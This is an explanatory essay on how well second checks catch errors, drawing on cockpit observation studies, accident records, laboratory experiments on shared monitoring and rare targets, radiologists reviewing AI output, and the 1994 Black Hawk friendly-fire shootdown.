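In a NASA study, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) examined how these defences work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat. He noted every departure he saw from the airline's written procedures, however minor, and whether anyone corrected it.

Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Someone caught or discussed only 18% of them. The other pilot caught 63% of these, or about 11% of all deviations. The pilot who had made the deviation, air traffic controllers and others caught the rest, including 11 that Berman caught himself.

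The 18% is a poor measure of how well crews catch flying errors, because nearly two-thirds of the deviations were lapses in the checks themselves, such as failing to read a checklist from the card. Crews and others caught only 9% of those lapses. When the deviation was in operating the aircraft, the figure was 35%. The differences between particular kinds of deviation were larger still:

| Deviation | Number observed | Number caught | Share caught |
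|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Checklist not started | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Required spoken call late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Poor planning for contingencies | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Flow skipped and items set only from the checklist | 48 | 1 | 2% |
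| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that people catch the deviations that are easy to see or likely to cause trouble. A wrong autopilot entry soon turns the aircraft the wrong way. But if a pilot fails to verify a setting that happens to be correct, nothing goes wrong, and the crew keeps believing that two people checked it.

Lapses also tended to fall on the same flights. Berman saw at most two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. Crews that deviated more before take-off also deviated more afterwards (r = 0.54). If the crews that make the most mistakes also check least carefully, more errors will get through than the average rates imply, just as the multiplication rule underestimates missed errors when some are harder to catch than others.

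The researchers traced the consequences of these deviations on 31 of the flights, and 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. The most common was a late or missing call at 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude, when a chime sounds anyway and the autopilot nearly always levels the aircraft correctly. About 9% left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed. Each flight also has hundreds of opportunities to deviate, and Dismukes and Berman put the rate at probably well under 1% per opportunity.

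Recording so many trivial lapses probably also lowered the catch rate, since pilots have little reason to mention them. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1999 study of cockpit audits in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a 2006 simulator study in which they detected and dealt with 63%. No second observer checked Berman's judgement, and he was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything. The true catch rate for errors that matter may well be much higher than 18%, though even at 63%, more than a third would get through.

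### Habit and expectation

Berman and Dismukes (2010) argue in *Designing a Better Error Trap* that many people find it hard to make themselves check the same thing carefully twice within a short time. This would explain why pilots so often skipped the flow and set the switches while reading the checklist, which saves time but leaves only one check instead of two.

In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without properly looking at it. One captain said the doors were closed while looking down at his flight bag. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. On another flight the captain looked straight at a switch and answered "On" when it was off. Berman and Dismukes call this looking without seeing. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights may see it there when it isn't. A colleague with the same experience has the same expectation,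 so the two pilots' misses can be correlated.

Pilots tend to stop monitoring when their workload is heavy, which is when they most need to monitor. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstabilised, meaning the aircraft's speed, path or settings were outside the airline's limits for a safe landing. Eight crews continued past the point where the rules required them to abandon the landing, and monitoring pilots left out mandatory warnings. All eight aircraft were back within limits before landing, but one was only 200 feet above the ground by then.

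These explanations are plausible, but Dismukes and Berman call them somewhat speculative. They did not interview the pilots about what they had done, and usually could not tell a deliberate shortcut from a slip.

According to *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002), airlines also gave pilots little reason to monitor well. Airlines traditionally called the second pilot the "pilot not flying" and did not list monitoring among that pilot's main duties. A first officer who watches the taxiway instead of entering take-off data may delay the departure, and the captain is likely to notice the delay more than the extra care.

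US Airways, where two of the paper's three authors were captains, renamed the role "pilot monitoring" and began planting subtle faults in simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that fails to level off. Trainees usually missed the first faults and sometimes the next, but had generally learned to watch for them by the third session. The airline had not yet measured whether this improved monitoring on real flights.

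### Rank and the reluctance to challenge

Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1%. Berman could not tell from his seat whether the first officers had missed the other deviations or had noticed them and said nothing.

Earlier simulator research, which Dismukes and Berman summarise, suggests that pilots sometimes notice an error but don't speak up. Captains tended to correct first officers with commands, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would make the captain lose face. But pilots of both ranks most often said they had let an error pass because it was minor, and next most often because they hadn't noticed it. Rank is therefore unlikely to explain all the missed deviations, especially as monitoring captains also missed more than 70%.

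Speaking up about everything can also cause problems. A first officer who keeps pointing out trivial slips can make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so can discourage the first officer from speaking at all. Some pilots find ways to raise problems tactfully. When one captain skipped the pre-departure briefing and just asked whether the first officer had any questions, the first officer said he would like a briefing and gave it himself. The captain then joined in.

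A first officer may see an error and let it pass, just as a junior nurse may defer to a senior colleague. Giving the second checker a different method or more time won't help with this. Dismukes and Berman recommend training in how to challenge, and suggest that airlines require monitoring pilots to state the size of a deviation, such as "20 knots fast". A first officer may find it easier to read out a number than to tell the captain that the approach is going badly.

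### What accident records can and cannot show

Failures to speak up also appear in accident investigations. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Investigators identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of the 70 left uncorrected an error that the Board considered a cause of the accident.

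Poor decisions were particularly likely to go unchallenged, making up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Often the captain had failed to do something, such as abandon a bad approach. A first officer then has to decide that the captain is wrong and when to say so, and there may be no obvious moment to speak. In one accident the captain did not relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer did not voice his concern in time.

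Accident files can show how a check fails but not how often, because they leave out the flights on which the second pilot prevented an accident. The 31 accidents therefore don't show that monitoring pilots miss 84% of serious errors. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors that will each cause a crash unless a colleague steps in. If colleagues catch 990 of them, investigators will find a monitoring failure in all ten of the resulting accidents. If colleagues catch only 100, investigators will find one in all 900. The share of accidents with a monitoring failure is 100% in both cases, although the catch rate is 99% in the first and 10% in the second.

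Captains were flying the aircraft in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of normal flights. This could be because first officers monitor less effectively than captains, or because captains choose to fly the harder legs, such as those in bad weather. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the difference.

### One person or two with an imperfect automated aid

The cockpit observations and accident records don't include pilots flying alone, so they can't show how much a second pilot adds. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on work carried out with Kathleen Mosier for NASA, describes an experiment on automation bias that compared one person with two. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss an event because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow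 a wrong instruction from the aid.

An earlier experiment in the same report measured how strong this tendency is in people working alone. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and said that the gauges were always right.

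Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Forty-eight students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Crews again faced six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Across all crews, solo and paired, they missed an average of 1.85 events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference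 to either number.

Skitka does not report separate averages for single students and pairs, but the overall figure allows a rough calculation. If pairs had performed like two independent people working at full effort, single students would have missed about 2.6 of the six events and pairs about 1.1. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. A gap of half an event could easily have gone undetected, so the second person may have helped a little.

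The result was likely poor partly because both students were watching the same aid, which primed them in the same direction, much as a first checker would. The co-pilot's arithmetic was also a distraction, and each student may have relied on the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it recorded only what the crew did, unlike later experiments that measured individual effort directly.

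The researchers also compared different kinds of training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for students told that they must verify the aid's instructions and 3.84 for those told that they could. An on-screen prompt to verify each instruction made no significant difference. Explaining these errors therefore worked better than ordering students to check, although even the best group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of missed events.

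Students doing a computer task for course credit differ greatly from airline crews, but professional pilots working in pairs also showed automation bias in a companion experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center. Experience and a colleague were evidently not enough to prevent it. Every crew in that experiment had two pilots, so it can't show whether pairs made fewer errors than a pilot would have made alone.

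### Flying with one pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Long-haul flights now often carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns sleeping, and this change could let them carry fewer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether having one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two.

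Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that no one can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. They found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking by a second pilot. Software could check some predictable tasks, but for many decisions the pilot would have to check his or her own work. In a simulator exercise with a medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together.

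A second pilot is also a backup, which a second nurse usually isn't. If the flying pilot falls ill, the other is well placed to notice and can take over. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, fellow crew members took an average of 90 seconds to detect it. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match a fellow pilot. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

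A pilot asleep elsewhere on the aircraft is a poor substitute for one in the next seat. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. The pilot left at the controls may not be very alert either. In a simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

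Not all the results favoured keeping two pilots at the controls. Crews who had just ended a single-pilot period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not had such a period. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the exercise did not test how well one pilot copes alone.

The NASA observations also support having a second pilot, despite the low catch rate. On one flight, the first officer heard a ground controller give another aircraft an instruction that would have brought it nose to nose with their own, and challenged it at once. On another, the first officer noticed during the take-off roll that the captain had not engaged the automatic throttle, and switched it on. Nobody knows how often a pilot flying alone would catch such mistakes.

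The European findings do not show that flying with one pilot in cruise would cause more accidents. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the conclusion applies to current cockpit designs. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they planned to use. EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends any change. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the original target was 2027.

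As with the English plan to drop nurses' double-checks, the people who want to remove the second check have to show that safety won't suffer. Crashes are too rare for airlines to show this by counting them in a trial. Even in the late 1980s, a passenger boarding an American airliner had less than a one in five million chance of dying on the flight, so detecting a doubling of the risk would take many millions of flights. Regulators will have to rely on simulators and on less serious errors, so they need to know which of those errors would lead to an accident if nobody caught them.

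## Laboratory experiments on people who share a monitoring task

Researchers usually have to study double-checks on wards and in cockpits as they find them. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign people to work alone or with a partner and use a computer to log every check each person makes. This helps them separate reduced effort from correlated misses, which Skitka's crew experiment could not do.

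### A simulated chemical plant

Cymek and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Berlin. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, spent about 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant, doing three jobs at once. They calculated how much of each chemical to order, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system. The system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another ("temperature high", for example) and announced what it would do. The researchers described it as reliable but not perfect. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings and compare them with it. If they did nothing for five seconds, the next chamber appeared.

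Some participants worked alone. The others each met a partner, who then sat behind a partition and did the same supervision task. The partners could not talk to each other, and each had sole charge of their own chemicals and coolant. The researchers told them that only the pair's result would count, so both would get credit if either caught an error in the automation.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs checked 125 when a check by either partner counted, which was not significantly more than one person alone (p = 0.18).

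The difference between the groups grew over the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. The pairs were ahead of people working alone for about the first eight minutes, but then their lead almost vanished. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue over an eight-hour shift.

People in pairs rated their motivation and performance about as highly as people working alone did, so checkers' self-reports are again a poor measure of how carefully they check.

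### What the pairs should have achieved

People working alone left 22% of the diagnoses unchecked. If two people in a pair had each checked at that rate, and their omissions had overlapped only by chance, both would have skipped about 5% of the diagnoses. People with a partner left 41% unchecked, so on the same assumption about overlap, both would have skipped about 17%.

| | Diagnoses checked, out of 144 |
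|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 |
| Two independent people at full effort (calculated) | 137 |
| Two independent people at the reduced effort (calculated) | 120 |
| Pairs in the experiment | 125 |

The pairs did slightly better than the calculation for reduced effort predicted, so reduced effort alone could explain why they fell short of 137, without assuming that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses.

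They may still have done so in some pairs, because averages hide differences between people. If one partner checks everything and the other almost nothing, the pair checks all 144 diagnoses, although the partners average only about 72 each. A few such pairs could have offset others in which both partners skipped the same items.

The experiment was also not designed to reveal shared blind spots. The automation never failed, so the researchers counted checks rather than errors caught. Two people can open the same readings and both miss a problem, but their clicks would still count as checks.

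The pairs' advantage of 13 checks is also very uncertain. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 fewer checks than a single person to 31 more. That range includes both no benefit from the second person and the full benefit of 25 checks that the multiplication rule predicts. The evidence that individuals did less is stronger (p = 0.03), but the size of the drop is also uncertain.

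Someone who skipped a check had more time for the chemicals and the coolant, which nobody else was looking after. The researchers did not report how well people did those other jobs, so part of the drop may have been a sensible division of attention rather than loafing.

### Expecting individual feedback

The pairs in this experiment had little reason to do more than their share, because nobody was going to assess them individually. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two further experiments that tested whether this was the problem. People again worked alone or with a partner, but this time the researcher counted how many automation failures they found. One aim was to repeat the earlier result, and it held up. People who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair as a whole did no better than one person. In an earlier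 experiment with 46 people, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had also found that people with a partner checked the automation less often.

Other participants also had a partner but expected individual feedback after the experiment. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and these pairs did have an advantage over individuals.

Suppose two people miss failures independently, and sharing the task makes each catch 25% fewer than they would alone. The second person still adds a benefit unless each would find about 89% or more of the failures alone. If each would find 70% alone, for example, the two would still find 77% together. The better people are at the task, the fewer failures they leave for a partner to catch, so a smaller loss is enough to cancel the benefit.

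The remedy fits the explanation Latané and colleagues gave for their shouting experiment, in which nobody could pick out one voice from the group. It also fits an older study of routine error-checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997). Conte and Jacobs found that a backup system can strengthen or obscure a person's accountability, and that more accountable people worked longer and more accurately.

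In the laboratory, a promise of feedback was enough. An employer would have to keep that promise, which requires knowing who missed what. Researchers can easily tell because they plant every failure, but it is hard to know on a hospital ward, where a missed error may never be discovered.

### Checking after somebody else

The partners in these experiments worked at the same time, but in most workplace double-checks one person finishes before the other starts. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in *Sequential human redundancy* (2022), which is summarised in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second checker could see the first checker's results. The first checker made almost no mistakes. As the second checkers learned this, they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who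 worked alone.

A second check like this can still be worth having. Suppose the first person catches 95 of 100 defects, and the second would normally catch 90% of the remaining five but relaxes and catches only 40%. Three defects get through instead of 0.5, but five would have got through without the second person. Even a lazy second check cannot increase the number of missed defects if the first person works as carefully as ever and the second never overturns a correct catch.

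The first person sometimes works less carefully too. Both partners became less careful in the plant simulation, as did the early-career nurses who went first in the 2026 nurse trial. A study that tests only the second person can't detect this.

### A robot as the first checker

For *Lean back or lean in?*, researchers at the same Berlin university replaced the first person with a robot. Forty-two students looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurry except inside a small window that the students moved around, so the computer could record how much of each board they looked at and for how long.

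About half of the students worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw marks around the defects it had supposedly found. For the first three-quarters of the session, the marks were all correct. In the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, missing 15%, while students with the robot found 3.30, missing 34%. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and spent about the same time on it. The researchers suggest that students with the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it uncovered, much like the pilots who looked at a switch without seeing its position. If so, counting checks, as in the 2016 experiment, can understate how much less careful people become when they have a partner.

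The evidence for this is limited, with only five defects per person. The reported p-value of 0.029 also seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to teamwork, is that students with the robot stopped expecting unmarked defects because they saw none on the first 240 boards. Students working alone came across a defect on about every fourth board.

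The robot still helped a great deal. It marked 91 of the 96 defects in the experiment, and the students found an average of 3.3 of the other five. If nobody removed a correct mark, robot and student together found about 98% of the defects, compared with 80% for students working alone. If the students with the robot had stayed as alert as those working alone, the figure would have been 99%. Their inattention roughly doubled the number of missed defects, from 0.8 to 1.7 per student, but a student working alone missed about 19.

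### Independent and collaborative checks on a railway

In a larger experiment, reported in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people to spot misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs that checked independently were more accurate than pairs that checked together.

People also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Nurses often blame them for poor double-checks and may still be right, because a half-hour simulation is much less demanding than a ward. Everybody worked in pairs, so the experiment shows that independent checks work better than collaborative ones, but not how much either adds to a single check.

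### Why an earlier review was more negative

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the evidence from outside healthcare and found two studies on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. In all nine, two people were no better than one at detecting errors. That sounds considerably worse than the 2018 result for pairs who expected individual feedback.

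Part of the difference is statistical. In a small study, "no better" often means the researchers could not tell a gain from chance. The 2016 Berlin experiment counts as a negative result by this standard, even though its pairs made 13 more checks. The reviewers summarised the studies in words without pooling their numbers, so nine studies with small gains would have looked the same as nine with no gain.

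Low statistical power can only partly explain this result. If each study had a one in three chance of detecting a real gain, the chance that all nine would miss it is less than 3%. The review is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit that appears in every kind of task, but only weak evidence against a small one.

The other part may be that pairs work under very different conditions. In the Berlin experiment, the second person helped when the partners expected individual feedback, but added little when they shared all the credit. In the rail experiment, pairs did better when they checked independently. A review that only compares pairs with individuals will mix these conditions together, and if most of its studies used shared credit or had people check together, the overall result for pairs will be poor.

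### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if nobody else is checking. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search pictures for a target, including in a simulated airport baggage screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

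Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report one. Rarity made no clear difference to sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards reporting nothing. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published.

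Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people as they searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Experience does not protect people from the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal screening than in that session.

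This creates a problem for layered safeguards, because a good first layer leaves fewer errors for the second to catch. Suppose 100 of 200 bags contain a weapon. A screener who sees all the bags misses 7% of the weapons, so seven get through. If a scanner first removes 99 of the 100 bags with weapons, the screener sees the remaining 101 bags, of which about 1% contain a weapon. When weapons are that rare, the screener misses 30% of them, so an average of 0.3 get through.

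The scanner has made everyone much safer, but multiplying its miss rate by the screener's old miss rate would predict that only 0.07 weapons get through, less than a quarter of the true figure. The screener's miss rate has risen, and this can happen even if the screener doesn't trust the scanner or know that it exists. Hiding the first verdict prevents priming, but it doesn't prevent this rise unless the errors that the first layer caught stay in the pile for the second checker to find.

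It is unclear how far the miss rate would rise if errors were much rarer. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of pictures, so they are a poor guide to errors that occur once in 10,000 items. Still, the effect is a reason to be careful with miss rates from any trial with many planted errors. The nurses in the 2026 trial met planted errors often and might well catch a smaller share of errors on an ordinary shift.

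### More checkers and more feedback

Wolfe and colleagues found that adding a second person did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies they tested, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling the searchers how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms.

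Larger groups can do worse if they decide by majority. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely when each voter is more likely than not to be wrong.

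In most double-checks, one objection is enough to stop the process, without a majority. If two people each missed 51% of the cells and their misses were independent, they would both miss only about 26%. But the low-prevalence effect would have increased both people's miss rates, and together they would raise more false alarms than either would alone.

The low-prevalence effect complicates the case for feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's criterion more when they learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In the Berlin experiments, feedback helped because people expected somebody to judge their own work at the end. An organisation could easily introduce feedback after every item when it needs people to expect a review of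 their own work. Caruso and colleagues' finding also means that laboratory figures may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right.

Epping and colleagues found a way around this in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and used them to give feedback. When half of those known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases in a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

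### People checking work that AI has already screened

In several recent studies, an AI system gives its judgment before a person does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the most worrying results, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

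People also accept more wrong suggestions when objecting takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures on carbon emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one let more errors pass than the others did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect, so holding people accountable for their own work, as in the Berlin experiments, may matter more than money.

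People do not always trust machines too much, though. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They could see the areas marked by the first reader, which was either an AI system or another radiologist. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because they dismissed its false alarms. Telling them who the first reader was raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

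The second readers did much worse on cancers that the first reader had missed, catching 20 of 52 and missing 62%. Radiologists who read first missed about 16% of cancers. A correlation of about 0.5 between the two readers' misses would produce a gap of this size. Some of the cancers were no doubt hard for anybody to see, but an image without a mark may also have reassured the second reader, and the study can't separate these causes.

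The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. A second checker who can overrule the first can discard the first checker's correct detections, which was not possible in the earlier example with 100 defects. The net effect of the second reading was to raise detections from 316 to 323 in 368 readings of a breast with cancer. Cancer was far more common in this study than in real screening, so the second readers did not face the low-prevalence effect.

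*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* suggests that radiologists change how they work when they use AI. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The normal ones may have been easier to read, so the shorter time does not prove that anyone was careless.

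People can keep some independence by searching an image before they see the computer's marks on it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who searched mammograms this way missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, and did not raise more false alarms.

Checking less after a reliable first layer can also be perfectly sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking AI drafts if checking takes time and missed errors are costly. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, and κ the average time it takes to find one. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ). If a missed error costs c minutes later on, and one found in time costs R minutes to fix, the best checking time leaves an error in a fixed share of drafts:

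share of drafts that still contain an error = κ / (c − R)

This holds as long as q is above that value. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the share is about 0.85% whether the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong or only 2%, because the checker spends less time on each draft when fewer are wrong. The multiplication rule therefore fails even though nobody has been careless. Improving the first layer saves time but does not reduce the errors that get through until the AI gets fewer than 0.85% of drafts wrong, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

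However, the checker has to know how reliable the first layer is. Lijo tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check financial briefs against company filings. About 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true error rate, but when they gave a rate of 3%, wrong figures got through in 9 of 40 briefs. In all nine, the model had not looked up the line that would have exposed the mistake. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified made little difference. The test used one model following costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people behave, but it shows that overconfidence in a first check can weaken a second one even when the second checker is a machine.

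## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and latent conditions in layered defences

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear and nobody was attacking the fighters. Several safeguards against this kind of mistake, run by different people, all failed on the same flight: an airborne control crew, an electronic identification system, a close look at the target by two pilots, and rules about reporting unidentified aircraft.

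The helicopters and fighters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which a coalition protected Iraqi Kurds after the Gulf War and barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. The fullest check on the official investigation is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), an audit for Congress in which the General Accounting Office (GAO) interviewed more than 160 people. Much of the evidence about what the fighter pilots saw and thought comes from the pilots, who faced possible prosecution, so some caution is needed.

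### Flight rules, controllers and electronic identification

Under the operation's standing orders, fighters had to search the no-fly zone with radar before any other aircraft entered. Staff at the task force's headquarters wrote these orders and the daily flight schedule, which were meant to tell pilots which aircraft they might meet. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the task force had exempted Army helicopters, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. The schedule listed only "as required" for their flying times, because their missions changed from day to day. Headquarters relied on the control crew to tell the fighters where the helicopters were.

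That crew worked aboard an AWACS, an Air Force radar plane that tracked and directed aircraft from over Turkey. The crew knew the Black Hawks were in the zone, because the helicopter pilots had checked in and later reported leaving Zakhu for Irbil, a city much deeper inside it. Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar, and their symbol disappeared from the controllers' screens. The F-15s arrived at about this time. The lead pilot soon found a slow, low-flying aircraft on radar and reported it twice. A controller replied the first time that he had no contact there, and the second time that he did. Nobody mentioned friendly helicopters, even though the AWACS received friendly identification signals from them for several minutes before the attack.

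Each controller could assume that the helicopters were someone else's job. The en route controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another controller handled those inside it. The en route controller should have handed the helicopters over at the border, but crews usually left helicopters with him because they rarely flew far past it. He thought the Black Hawks were still close to the border and had not looked up the code name of their destination. The surveillance staff thought they had to track only aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers thought surveillance had to track every unknown aircraft. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the helicopters' missing symbol, but the director didn't respond and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds.

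The controllers were working together for the first time, so experienced staff had come along as a "shadow crew" to answer questions and explain local practice. One member of the shadow crew was on a break in the galley, and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

The electronic layer depended on both services. A fighter sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. Army crews set the transponders, and Air Force pilots sent the queries and read the replies. The lead pilot got no reply when he tried a general signal called Mode I. When he tried an encrypted one called Mode IV, it showed "friendly" for about a second before the reply disappeared. He later put this down to a system fault.

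The president of the Air Force's accident board said the Mode I reply was missing because the Black Hawks were using the code for flights outside the zone. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the pilot described for some of his queries, the fighter should have displayed a reply regardless of the code. Neither the board nor GAO could explain the missing Mode IV reply. The standing orders named Modes II and IV as the main means of identification. The helicopters were sending the right Mode II code, but the lead pilot had planned to use Modes I and IV. Without a clear electronic identification, the pilots had to identify the helicopters by sight.

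### "Tally two"

The lead pilot flew past the helicopters once, looked at them for three or four seconds, and identified them as Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and none of the pictures in the pilots' training showed a Black Hawk with these tanks. The accident board concluded that both pilots had flown too fast, too high or too far away to have much chance of seeing the American markings.

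The lead pilot announced two Hinds and asked his wingman, the pilot of the other F-15, to confirm. The wingman, who had looked for two or three seconds from further away, answered "Tally two", which the lead pilot took as confirmation. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He did not say at the time that he had failed to identify them, and the lead pilot did not ask what he meant. Leveson and colleagues point out that a policy of keeping radio messages short discouraged pilots from clearing up this sort of ambiguity.

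This was a primed double-check, because the wingman heard the answer before he gave his own. With a neutral question, such as "What type are they?", he would have had to name a type or admit that he couldn't. He might still have said Hind, since he had seen the same training pictures and had a worse view, but a vague reply would have been harder to mistake for a yes.

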